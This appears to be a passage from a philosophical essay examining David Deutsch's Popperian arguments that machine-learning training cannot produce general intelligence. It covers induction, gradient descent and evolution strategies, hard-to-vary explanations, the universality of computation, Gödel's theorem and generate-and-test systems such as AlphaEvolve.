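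Nielson replied that he had been discussing Campbell's theory, and trying to refute it, rather than proposing a new algorithm. He pointed out that nobody can program "the class of search algorithms" either, yet people find it useful to talk about that class. He gave up naive Bayes as a counterexample but kept linear regression. Elton agreed with all of Masrani's criticisms and admitted that they had rushed the paper.

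Masrani's version of naive Bayes proves less than it seems to, because the program loops over classes only when it labels a new case. During training it only counts, and counting involves no variants. His complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. If following a slope and picking the largest of ten numbers are both variation and selection, then knowing that training is variation and selection is little help in judging whether it resembles science.

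### Doing without induction

In a BioEssays article, John F. Allen relied on Popper to argue that "There is no induction machine" and that looking for one would waste resources. Gillies, who began his research career in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, replied in *Popper and computer induction* (2001). Miller sees even less to explain than Masrani does, and rejects Gillies's thesis that the successes of artificial intelligence cast doubt on the Popperian dismissal of inductive inference.

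Miller answers that learning machines may be impressive engineering but are "devoid of methodological significance". He argues that when a conclusion goes beyond its premises, someone has either guessed it or applied a procedure that they guessed would suit the task. If a machine succeeds with such a procedure, the guess was a good one, but the success does not justify relying on the procedure next time.

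This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that machine learning has solved Hume's problem, but it doesn't help Deutsch. If Popper's theory is compatible with any degree of success by learning machines, as Miller's argument suggests, then it cannot show that they are unable to achieve general intelligence.

Thornton proposes another way to do without induction. Popper had written that there was "no need even to mention induction" in explaining science, since scientists get the same results by eliminating hypotheses. Thornton also wants to avoid induction, but finds it implausible that simpler learners eliminate hypotheses. Young sunflowers turn with the sun and so in effect predict its path, but presumably they do not test hypotheses about it. He argues that a system will generalise as a side effect of finding a more efficient way to represent what it has already observed.

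In his example, somebody records the size, colour, behaviour and type of five birds. All are white swans of various sizes, some flying and others swimming. If each attribute has four possible values, each of the 20 entries carries 2 bits of information, for a total of 40. The system can replace all five records with references to one template, "small, medium or large white flying or swimming swan". Each replacement loses 2.58 bits because it doesn't specify which of six combinations of size and behaviour occurred. But the record now needs only nine entries, four for the template and five for the references, so the average entry carries (40 − 12.9)/9, or about 3.01 bits. The template also covers a medium white flying swan, which was not among the five. Just by compressing existing records, the system has in effect generalised that swans are white.

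Language models fit this account fairly well. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a word is the number of bits an ideal code based on the model's probabilities would need to record it, so a lower loss on the training text means that text could be stored more compactly. But Thornton has not removed the need for prior assumptions. Someone chose to describe the birds by size, colour, behaviour and type, and another choice might have produced another template. He also accepts that the implicit predictions come true only if the world is uniform in the relevant respects.

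### Guesses and calculations

Miller adopts the convention that rules constrain inferences but not guesses, which helps with step 2. By this standard, a gradient step is not a guess. In the two-point example, the program calculated one slope and moved w to 1.25, rather than trying several values and keeping the best. Anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same number. Chance can enter training through the starting parameters and the choice of examples for each batch, but once those are set, they determine the step.

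The program did not check whether changing w to 1.25 lowered the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the same rule would have moved w from 0.5 to 4.25 and raised the loss from 5.6 to 12.7, and plain gradient descent would have kept the worse value. So a single pass through Nielson and Elton's inner loop need not involve selection.

Yet a program can follow the same route by guessing. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that adds a small random number to every parameter of a network. The program keeps any change that lowers the loss and may keep one that raises it, but the larger the rise, the less likely it is to do so. They showed that in the limit of very small changes, the average path over many runs is the path of gradient descent. The procedure needs only one network that mutates repeatedly, not a population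 of competing networks.

Engineers calculate the gradient because guessing it is so inefficient. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) notes that the similarity between a random direction and the true gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the similarity is roughly 0.00003 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The method still works with enough guesses. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch using up to about a million random variants per step. They scored every variant and moved the parameters by an average of the random changes, weighted by score. The model's loss on test text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of a different design trained by ordinary gradient descent. They also proved that these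 steps approach the true gradient as networks grow, if the random changes are small enough.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried something even closer to guess and check. They took language models that had finished their main training and made variants by adding random numbers to the parameters, 5,000 variants in one test. They kept the best, typically 50, and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The method works because good variants are common near the parameters of a large model that gradient descent has already trained. They are rare near those of a small model, and so rare near those of an untrained one that random guessing is hopeless.

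Some of these methods do not need to find better variants. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on small sudoku puzzles, using 30 random variants per step. Partway through training, nearly all the variants at each step, and often all 30, were worse than the current model, but the model kept improving.

The two-point example shows how this can happen. Suppose w has reached 1.9 and the variants are 1.4 and 2.4. Both are worse than 1.9, but 2.4 is better than 1.4, so a small step towards 2.4 brings w closer to 2. Dailey and colleagues' method moves the parameters towards variants that score above the average of the 30 and away from those that score below it. When they instead took a small step towards the single best variant each time, the model improved more slowly. The program uses the variants to roughly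 estimate the slope, then discards them all. This is unlike Darwinian selection, in which some variants survive, and unlike Popper's account of science, in which the theory people keep is one they have tested.

Whether a gradient step is a guess or a calculation therefore matters less than one might expect. If a calculation and a long series of guesses can produce nearly the same network, its abilities will be nearly the same either way. A critic cannot argue that a network lacks creativity because a rule produced its parameters, since blind variation could have produced them too. Likewise, calling gradient descent "conjecture" does not give the network new abilities.

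### What remains of step 2

Training does not attempt to derive knowledge from data in Popper's sense. The data help to select among functions that the network could already represent, and the selection also depends on a bias that does not come from the data. Training does attempt to derive knowledge from data if that means statistical induction, but so did Popper's machine with the rolling balls.

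Velthoven and Marcus blame inductivism for the error of a classifier that mistakes green backgrounds for dogs. But a network found by pure guessing could make the same mistake, since "green means dog" fits nearly all of the training pictures. The error comes from the choice of pictures and a bias that favours the background over the animal.

If training is a kind of trial and error, the defenders of step 2 need to explain how it differs from the kind they attribute to people. They can point to at least two differences. First, training varies the parameters of a network whose design stays the same, whereas a scientist can introduce a concept that no earlier theory could express. This difference is hard to assess for a network that can represent almost any pattern in its data. Second, in training, a fixed score is the only test of each change, whereas a scientist can decide that the test was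 at fault, as Einstein did when Dayton Miller's experiments contradicted relativity. This difference applies to networks of any size. Neither difference depends on whether Popper was right about induction.

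## Explanatory knowledge and the universal explainer

Step 3 equates general intelligence with the ability to create new explanations, and according to step 5 this ability is all or nothing. Both steps rely on a particular definition of explanation. *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (Deutsch, 2015) defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists, how it behaves, and how that accounts for whatever people wanted to explain. For example, the sky looks blue because air scatters photons of different energies by different amounts. People have to guess at the scattering because they see only the blue.

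### Persephone and the tilted Earth

Deutsch gave his standard example in a 2009 TED talk, *A new way to explain explanation*. In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that forces her to return every year. When she does, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the Earth, grieves and makes the land cold. The myth is testable because if Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come to the whole Earth at once. A trip to Australia would have shown the Greeks that it does not.

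Deutsch objects that a storyteller can change nearly everything in the Persephone myth and still account for winter. In his own version, Persephone escapes from Hades and returns every spring to take revenge by cooling his domain, which drives the heat up to the surface and causes summer. Learning that Australia's seasons are reversed would not have helped the Greeks much, because they could have added that Demeter pushes the heat away from herself into the other hemisphere.

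The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts and keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the sun, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. The tilt is about 23.4 degrees. At a latitude of 50 degrees, this puts the noon sun 63.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 16.6 degrees at midwinter. Ignoring the effect of the air, level ground there gets about three times as much sunlight at noon in midsummer as in midwinter. Someone who wanted to predict harsher winters could not just raise the tilt to 40 degrees, because the midwinter sun at that latitude would then only reach the horizon at noon. If both hemispheres had winter at the same time, no small change would have made the theory fit.

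Deutsch calls such explanations hard to vary. He thinks testing matters only for them, because people can patch an easily varied story after every failed test and learn nothing.

This gives Popperians an answer to the theory that bread will start poisoning people at midnight. Nothing in the theory makes midnight special, so its supporters could just as well have chosen Thursday at noon. The theory also conflicts with what people know about digestion. I think this second reason matters more to a Popperian, because "bread nourishes" is also easy to vary without an account of digestion. Deutsch accepts that the quality of an explanation depends on what else people know at the time, and that a good explanation can be less true than a bad one.

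Explanations that are hard to vary also tend to have reach, meaning they solve problems beyond the ones people created them to solve. Astronomers who explained the Earth's seasons by the tilt of its axis could have predicted seasons on Mars without observing them, because Mars's axis also tilts, by about 25 degrees. To exempt Mars, they would have had to invent a reason why sunlight behaves differently there.

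### Prediction without explanation

Deutsch holds that a scientific theory is an explanation, from which predictions follow. A table that correctly listed the temperature in every town on Earth for every future day would be more accurate than any forecaster, but it would not explain why winters are cold. It also could not be used to find temperatures on Mars or on an Earth with a different tilt. An oracle that answered those questions too would be more useful, but somebody would still have to think of asking about the tilt.

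The distinction is less clear for a program than for a table. A short program that produced the same temperatures would probably have to encode some of the geometry of a tilted planet. An engineer might find Earth's tilt of 23.4 degrees in the code, change it to Mars's 25.2 and get the pattern of sunlight on Mars. Deutsch's definition does not settle whether such a program contains an explanation or only the engineer has one. The same question applies to a trained network, and we cannot answer it from the network's accuracy alone.

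A measure of how hard an explanation is to vary would help. In a LessWrong discussion of the talk, one commenter thought "hard to vary" just meant free of unnecessary detail. Another replied that "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary detail, but people can make it fit any behaviour.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge explanations of neural networks, proposes a formula. It scores an explanation E by

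hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity, and counts E as hard to vary if no small change improves the score. With base-2 logarithms and complexity in bits, an extra clause that costs 3 bits has to make the explanation more than eight times as accurate to be worth adding. This penalises patches like Demeter's banished heat. However, a formula that merely fits the data can also have the best score in its neighbourhood, whether or not anything in it corresponds to something real. And if the score did pick out good explanations, developers could train a program to maximise it, which would undermine Deutsch's view that they must give up fixed objectives.

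### Elton on networks and good explanations

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, had already tried to connect these ideas with deep learning. He asked why networks failed on data unlike their training data. A program that played the video game Breakout better than people failed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. Another program, trained on explosives and propellants, predicted that a sugar molecule would release a great deal of explosive energy. Elton contrasted these programs with physicists, who had predicted antimatter and black holes before anyone observed them. He concluded that deep learning would never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation.

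Elton distinguishes two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how much someone can change a model without changing its predictions, as when Deutsch replaced the marriage contract with revenge. External variability is how much someone has to change a model to fit new data, as the Greeks would have had to do after visiting Australia. He suggests measuring external variability by the length of the shortest program that turns the existing model into one that fits the new data. No general method can compute that length, so researchers would have to approximate it.

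Elton proposes measuring internal variability by counting the equally accurate versions of a model. Networks do badly by this standard, since training from different random starting points can produce equally accurate networks that rely on different features. But a simple count exaggerates the problem. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but these orderings are not rival explanations, just as a French translation of the tilt theory is not a new theory. A fair count would have to ignore such differences, and deciding which differences matter requires some idea of what the parts of the network represent.

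Elton ran no experiments, and his examples of failure are old. Even at the time, he noted that GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 on questions such as what would happen if someone poured bleach into a car's fuel tank. He also made two concessions that weaken step 3. He thought much of the brain, including most of perception and motor control, fits flexible models to data, much as deep learning does. And he allowed that a superintelligent machine might work as differently from a brain as an aeroplane does from a bird.

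Deutsch makes a better argument for putting explanation at the centre of general intelligence in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation that Joseph Walker published. Pinker, a psychologist, doubted that anyone needs a single system that does everything, because specialised ones are more efficient. Deutsch replied that if people in 1900 had been asked what knowledge would provide plentiful electricity by 2000, nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. A machine that could only think about the subjects its makers considered relevant would never have invented nuclear power. He applies the same argument to a machine's goals.

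This is a good reason to think that a system restricted to a fixed list of subjects will eventually get stuck, but it gives little indication of how much the system could do before then.

### A network that proposes whole rules

Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory Learning*, built a system based on Popper's ideas. They took from Deutsch the principle that a learner should keep or reject a conjecture as a whole rather than adjust it slightly after each observation.

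They tested the system on Odeen, a guessing game. Each object is a row of six places. A place can be empty or hold a red or blue piece, which is a square, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down, so there are 7⁶, or 117,649, possible rows. A secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", determines whether a row gets a green or a red tag. The player sees 32 tagged rows and has to tag 1,176 new ones.

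The system has two networks. Norelli and colleagues trained both on 1,438 games, each with its rule stated in words and 1,000 tagged rows. The first network reads tagged rows and writes a possible rule. The second reads a rule and a row and predicts the tag, so it has to learn what the words mean. In a new game, the first network writes 300 candidate rules, the second applies each of them to the 32 rows, and the program keeps the rule that gets the most tags right.

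For comparison, they trained single networks of similar size to predict tags directly from the examples. They counted a game as solved if a system's tags were closer to the correct rule's tags than to those of any of the roughly 25,000 other rules. None of the rules in the 1,132 test games was equivalent to a training rule.

| System | Games solved | Tags correct | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
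| Two networks | 77.7% | 98.0% | 73.7% |
| One network, also trained to write the rule | 22.5% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| One network, trained only on tags | 15.6% | 89.8% | none written |

The single networks got about 90% of the tags right but usually missed the rule, which is a small example of prediction without explanation. The two-network system also did better on new combinations of words. Its training rules included "exactly one" and "at least two" but never "exactly two", yet it solved 40% of the 72 test games that used that phrase, compared with 4% and 0% for the single networks.

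Science is much easier in Odeen than in the real world. The 32 rows always ruled out every rule but one, and a program could have tried all 25,000 rules. With 500 training games instead of 1,438, the system solved only 31.9% of the test games. An Odeen rule also describes which rows get a green tag but not why. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* asks for conjectures that change the hypothesis space itself, whereas the two networks only recombined a vocabulary their makers supplied. Still, ordinary training on fixed objectives produced both the network that guesses and the one that checks, so training can at least produce a system that proposes whole rules and rejects them.

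The work appeared at a machine-learning workshop in 2023, and the team turned Odeen into a task for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Norelli (2024) reports in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* that language models did no better than chance on the task while people solved it completely, and that this was the widest gap between the two in the collection. The models tested are several generations old.

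### The case for universality

Deutsch argues that the ability to explain is all or nothing. His argument starts from the universality of computation, which he also used in 2012 to argue that AGI must be possible. He proved this principle for a universal quantum computer, and an ordinary computer can compute the same functions, though often much more slowly. So no brain, alien or machine can compute something that a universal computer cannot.

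In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022), Deutsch said that human brains are universal computers limited only by speed and memory, and that people can add more of both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He added that special hardware for love or mathematical insight would make no difference, because an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to the rest of the brain.

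The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond human understanding as quantum theory is beyond that of chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces Deutsch's answer from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that computers can remove the obstacle if it is speed or memory, and that otherwise the suggestion is "just another claim that the world is not explicable", no better than a belief in the goddess Persephone.

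Deutsch concludes that people and AGIs can understand the same things, and that nothing could be qualitatively above them. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person".

The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to explaining. Deutsch often points out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, but it explains nothing. A universal explainer therefore needs the right program as well as universal hardware, and Deutsch has to show that people already have such a program. Computational universality has an exact definition and proofs, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats explanatory universality as something researchers have yet to define or prove.

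Deutsch's own view of apes makes the difficulty clearer. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. If so, apes and people differ mainly in their programs, and some other program might be as far beyond the human one as the human one is beyond the ape's. Deutsch could reply that people could install the better program. But on his account an ape could have a human program installed too, and nobody concludes from this that apes can already understand quantum theory.

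Deutsch's reply to Rees has a similar gap. If aliens understood something that people could not, it would still have an explanation. Rees's suggestion would make the world inexplicable only if all explainers could understand the same things, which is what Deutsch is trying to prove.

### Speed, memory and understanding

One LessWrong commenter objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and no person or AI has that. Another answered that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This reasonably defends the claim about range, but range can be a very weak guide to performance. A program that lists every possible string of symbols and checks whether each one is a valid proof would, given unlimited time, find every proof that any mathematician could find in the same formal system. With 100 symbols and a proof 50 symbols long, it might have to check about 10¹⁰⁰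 strings. At 10¹⁸ strings a second, that would take around 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Other commenters denied that running a computation amounts to understanding it. One imagined using an endless notebook to compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and being unable to make sense of the result. Another, recalling kindergarten, argued that a small child could learn the symbol manipulations behind a piece of semiconductor physics without knowing what they were for or being able to recover a forgotten step. This commenter agreed that a gradually enlarged brain might come to understand anything, but doubted that its owner could explain it all to the earlier, unenlarged self.

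*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) adds that radical enhancement would create a different kind of mind, so it cannot show what people are capable of now. Deutsch need not accept that enhancement creates a different kind of mind, but his argument then concerns what people could become. It does not rule out an AGI that is temporarily far better than any unaided person at finding explanations.

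### Patel's objections

Patel asked whether people who cannot add up a bank deposit slip could create the theory of quantum computing. He said 21 to 24 percent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. Deutsch replied that brain damage can limit people, but that a group this large must differ in knowledge and interests rather than hardware. He compared them to Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but does not want to enough to learn it.

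Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured factor might be responsible, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. He suggested that adults might be responding to something about the child's appearance, which identical twins share. Patel replied that parents in different families would then all have to react unconsciously to a trait that researchers have never identified.

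Deutsch is right that a correlation does not reveal its cause, and Pinker agrees that genes can affect behaviour indirectly, such as by leading people to choose certain surroundings. But Deutsch's alternative explanation does poorly by his own standard that good explanations are hard to vary, because he could change the ages, the treatment and the trait, and the explanation would account for the correlation just as well.

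Differences in IQ do not refute universality, since a slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one. They are stronger evidence against Hall's claim that everyone has an equal capacity to learn. *Episode 53* of a podcast with Bruce Nielson describes Patel's essay "Contra David Deutsch on AI" as a defence of IQ theory against Deutsch's admirers. It also asks whether Hall's claim follows from universality, which it does not seem to. *Episode 54* criticises what Patel called the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis", but credits him with admitting that it has problems.

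Patel's example of a cat bears more directly on step 5. The cat climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another animal do this. Patel thought this looked like a conjecture and a test, and so a limited form of creativity. Deutsch attributed it to a sophisticated inherited program that also lets cats jump on branches. He said that animals cannot tell stories, and that telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. By the end of that year ChatGPT was writing stories on request, so defenders of step 5 need either a different test or a reason why those stories do not count. Deutsch told Pinker that novelty is not enough, since even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen.

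### Gradual progress towards a jump

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch guesses that AGI will arrive in a single jump from something much less powerful. He thinks intermediate levels are conceivable but knows of no good argument for them, and he notes that creativity and consciousness seem to have arrived together in humans.

Jumps of this kind do happen in computing. An engineer with only AND and OR gates cannot build a circuit whose output turns off when an input turns on. Adding NOT gates, which reverse a signal, lets the engineer build a circuit for any finite table of inputs and outputs. The range of possible circuits expands suddenly, but an engineer who already has AND and OR gates is closer to this jump than one who has no gates.

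Even if explanatory universality arrives all at once, people may make gradual progress towards it. Deutsch denies that better chatbots are such progress, because he thinks they only get better at pretending to think. He may be right, but this does not follow from universality arriving all at once. It requires a separate argument that training produces none of the parts a universal explainer needs.

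The jump also makes it harder to say how far away AGI is, because if the ability appears all at once, earlier systems need not show any trace of it. Deutsch told Pinker that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, but in that case the absence of signs would be only weak evidence that it is far off.

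## Whether training can produce a creative program

Step 4 moves from a claim about training to a claim about whatever training produces. Even if training creates no explanations, a trained program might, just as a factory that makes no music can build pianos that do. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* and in his conversation with Naval about ChatGPT, Deutsch explained why he thinks creativity is different.

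### Choosing among guesses

Deutsch uses the example of fire-making to argue that Bayesian updating cannot supply a new guess. Suppose a learner watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and considers two explanations, that the person is making a trough or decorating the wood, giving each a probability of 0.5. The person then packs dry kindling into the groove. If the learner thinks someone making a trough would do this 2% of the time and someone decorating the wood 1% of the time, the probability of a trough rises to two thirds. But the person is making a fire, an explanation the learner never considered and that updating cannot add.

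Deutsch is right about the rule, but engineers don't give a network a short list of functions. It can represent a great many that nobody has thought of. Training can also produce a program that makes its own guesses, as it did with the network that wrote rules for Odeen, although the network's makers supplied the vocabulary.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, extends the objection by comparing a language model to a pocket calculator. The network's design, the word pieces it reads and writes, and the length of text it can take in determine which family of functions it can compute. Every stage of training adjusts the parameters to select a function from that family, but none adds new functions to it. Some errors therefore cannot be corrected, because the family has no way to express the correction. For example, a program that can represent only how often low barometer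 readings and storms occur together cannot express the fact that pushing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm. Thomas concludes that a general intelligence must be able to change its own hypothesis space, such as by introducing a new variable or mechanism, whereas today engineers have to make these changes.

However, every machine has a fixed boundary at some level. A laptop has a fixed set of instructions, yet people can run new kinds of program on it. A language model could likewise introduce a new concept in the text it writes, with no change to its design. Deutsch's own example of a creative step is of this kind. He told Naval that Darwin solved a very old problem by giving the existing words "natural" and "selection" a new meaning.

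Deutsch also remarked that *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere in the space of all hundred-page books, but that nobody could find it by searching that space. A language model gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability, so Darwin's book lies inside the model's boundary too, along with vast amounts of nonsense. Because that boundary excludes no text, it can't be the reason a trained network would fail to find the book.

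Thomas has a better point about what happens after training. When a finished model makes a mistake in conversation, its parameters normally stay the same, so it learns nothing lasting. But Thomas counts external memory among the changes that enlarge a hypothesis space, so an engineer who lets a model keep notes has partly met the demand. Thomas would credit the engineer for that, but giving a model a memory doesn't make the engineer the source of its later ideas, just as nobody credits Darwin's ideas to whatever gave him a memory.

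### Fixed objectives

Deutsch's main example of progress in the wrong direction is chess programs, which improved by narrowing their search. If each position allows 30 moves, looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. A program that considers only the three most promising moves at each position examines 59,049. In Deutsch's view, a chess program's inability to think of anything else "is the very means by which it plays chess".

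People narrow their search too. Naval suggested to Deutsch that creative people seem to rule out vast numbers of conjectures before they consider any. People can return to a line of thought they have dismissed, which is a real difference, but it means that narrowing itself is not the problem. Chess is also an unusual case. Developers used the same next-word objective for chess games, contracts and proofs and reduced the loss on all of them together, so the range of subjects grew without a change in the objective.

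Deutsch argues more broadly that a thinker must be free to revise its objectives. He therefore expects a stream of external rewards and punishments to be "poison" to an AGI, as he thinks it is to creative thought in people.

This argument treats the objective that shapes a program as if it were the objective the program pursues. In a chess program the two are nearly the same, because the program evaluates each position by its prospects of winning. A trained language model does not calculate its training loss when it answers a question, and its parameters could produce behaviour with some other aim, or with none. Similarly, natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception, take vows of celibacy and study prime numbers.

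### Evolution as a counterexample

Natural selection is also the best reason to doubt step 4 as a whole. It has no foresight and no theory of creativity, and it favours only reproduction, yet it produced beings who explain things. A reader quoted in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* argued that evolution selected brains for generally useful algorithms, and that "a mountain of GPUs and some reinforcement learning" could do the same. Thomas accepts the argument's premise that evolution creates knowledge but not explanatory knowledge.

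Deutsch's own theory of human origins strengthens this counterexample. He argues that creativity evolved because it helped people preserve their culture, not because it helped them innovate, since for hundreds of thousands of years they hardly innovated at all. On his account, copying fire-making takes understanding, so selection for faithful copying produced minds that could understand. The main stage of language-model training also rewards faithful copying, in this case of what people have written, so on Deutsch's theory it is not an obviously hopeless way to produce understanding.

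Deutsch can reply that apes copy simple actions using inborn tricks, without understanding them, and that a network with trillions of words to learn from may have enough tricks to do without understanding too. He told Naval that ChatGPT did mathematics like students who have taken so many practice tests that they have a feel for them but have never learned any mathematics. If tricks are enough to predict text, training creates no pressure to understand it. This is a good objection, but it concerns what networks actually learn, which could differ from one skill to another, so it no longer supports a claim about what training could ever produce.

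A Popperian might also deny that evolution had a fixed objective. What counts as a successful animal depends on its rivals, its predators and, for early humans, the culture around it. Nobody chose any of these, whereas developers choose the scoring rule for a language model. Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves face rivals that improve, but the rules of the game stay the same. A changing environment may be essential to producing general minds, or may only be one way of keeping the problems difficult.

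Deep Dish, whose blogger shares much of Deutsch's view, gives another reason for doubt. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could play an immense number of games and learn at the end of each whether it had won. In the blogger's words, "Almost nothing in real life looks like this!" But natural selection had a much worse signal, since an animal has offspring only a few times in its life, and this reveals almost nothing about which of its thoughts were useful. Evolution shows that a poor signal can be enough given billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, though developers may not be able to provide the equivalent. Ben Chugg, a podcaster quoted in the same post, makes the related point that although a theorem guarantees that any function can be approximated by some neural network, that network may be impossibly large, and training may never find it.

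Experience with artificial evolution supports both sides. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* describes how programmers usually get satisfactory results only after much adjustment, and only on suitable problems. A Popperian can infer that much of the knowledge came from the programmers. But *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects researchers' anecdotes about evolving programs that surprised them, and the researchers cannot have supplied a solution they did not foresee.

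Deutsch's main objection to evolving AGIs in a virtual world is the suffering it would involve. He also worries that the simulated people might get stuck in a static culture, as early humans did. Both are good reasons not to run the experiment, but they assume that it might work. If so, a process could produce a creative program without anyone understanding creativity, and step 4 needs a further reason why training, unlike evolution, could not. This doesn't refute the weaker claim that nobody has explained why training should succeed, but evolution produced creative humans without anyone having explained how it would.

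### Disobedience

Deutsch calls a creative program a DATA, or "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", and today's software a TOM, or "Totally Obedient Moron". For Deutsch, disobedience means more than failing to follow instructions. He once asked ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates and his friends in which the young Plato had a wrestler's build. The program drew Plato without a shirt, and Deutsch could not get it to add one. When it got another instruction wrong in the same exchange, Hall joked that it was disobedient, and Deutsch answered, "If only." Hall's example of real disobedience is a physicist who refuses to accept part of an established theory and sets out to change it.

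Deutsch also ordered ChatGPT to disobey him. It tried to comply but, he said, didn't understand the request. The order would puzzle a person too, since anyone who disobeys it has obeyed it. Deutsch illustrates the problem with an imaginary school that teaches disobedience and gives extra credit to pupils who skip the exam. He concludes that nobody can test for disobedience. If he is right, a chatbot's apparent failure to disobey is weak evidence that it can't.

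Hall pointed out that a chatbot that refused to chat might be an AGI, but its developers would discard it as a failure. This suggests a better argument against training, which is that a scoring rule that rewards compliance will tend to remove any independence that appears. Deutsch's history of early humans partly answers this argument. He says their cultures suppressed new ideas almost completely for thousands of centuries, yet every generation of children was still born creative, because copying their elders required it. But those cultures punished people without changing their genes, whereas training changes the network itself. Whether training would remove the ability to disobey or only the habit probably depends on whether the network needs that ability for something the scoring rule rewards.

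### Undefinability and Gödel's theorem

Deutsch argued in *Creative blocks* that nobody can specify a creative program's outputs in advance. In his later conversation with Naval, he went further and called creativity, knowledge and explanation "fundamentally impossible to define". If someone could define them, he argued, they could set up a formal system based on the definition, and a program built to that definition could never get outside the system. He said a program that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, because Gödel had to step outside those axioms and explain them.

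In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program could list, then there are true statements about numbers that it cannot prove. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also describe proofs. He then constructed a sentence, G, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

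Deutsch's example isn't quite right. The axioms of arithmetic do not prove the Gödel sentence G, but they do prove Gödel's theorem that if they are consistent, G has no proof. But they don't include any reason to treat certain numbers as standing for proofs. Supplying that reason is presumably what Deutsch means by explaining the system from outside.

A more serious problem is that the argument would apply to every program. A program's code and starting state determine how it responds to any input, so a logician can treat everything it would ever assert as the theorems of one formal system. Adding G as an axiom does not avoid this, because a program that kept adding such axioms would still be a single program with an unprovable sentence of its own. An AGI would be a program too, and Deutsch argues from the universality of computation that some program can do what a brain does. So if Gödel's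 theorem prevented trained networks from being creative, it would also prevent people, and the AGI that Deutsch holds possible, from being creative.

Deutsch could reply that creative programs can exist, but that nobody can write down in advance what makes a program creative and then build one to match. In 2019 he wrote that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. That claim is compatible with an AGI being a program, but it does not make creativity undefinable. Whether a program eventually stops is exactly defined, even though Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program. Defining stopping also does not limit what the programs that stop can do.

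If creativity has no definition, that seems to be a bigger problem for Deutsch's preferred route than for training, because his route requires somebody to work out what creativity is before programming it. Natural selection produced human creativity without a definition, and nobody gave language models a definition of a joke. A Popperian can answer that people often understand things they can't define. I think that is true, but then developers don't need a definition either. They can reward work that seems to require creativity, such as proving theorems that nobody has proved.

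### Generate and test with a language model

Thomas argues that language models seem creative because the person using the model thinks of ideas, asks pointed questions, spots mistakes and keeps the conversations that went well. On this account, much of the intelligence in published transcripts comes from that person. One way to check this is to let a program do the selecting.

AlphaEvolve does that. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced it as a system for discovering algorithms. One of its problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as anyone can check with seven coins, but in most higher dimensions nobody knows. The user describes the problem, writes a simple starting program and supplies an evaluator, which is a piece of code that scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve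 then repeats four steps:

1. It puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt, together with the user's advice.
2. A language model rewrites parts of the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The better programs go into the pool for later prompts.

In most of the mathematical work in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the evolving programs searched for an answer within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than constructing one directly. Each program was scored by the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could then start a search through millions of candidates.

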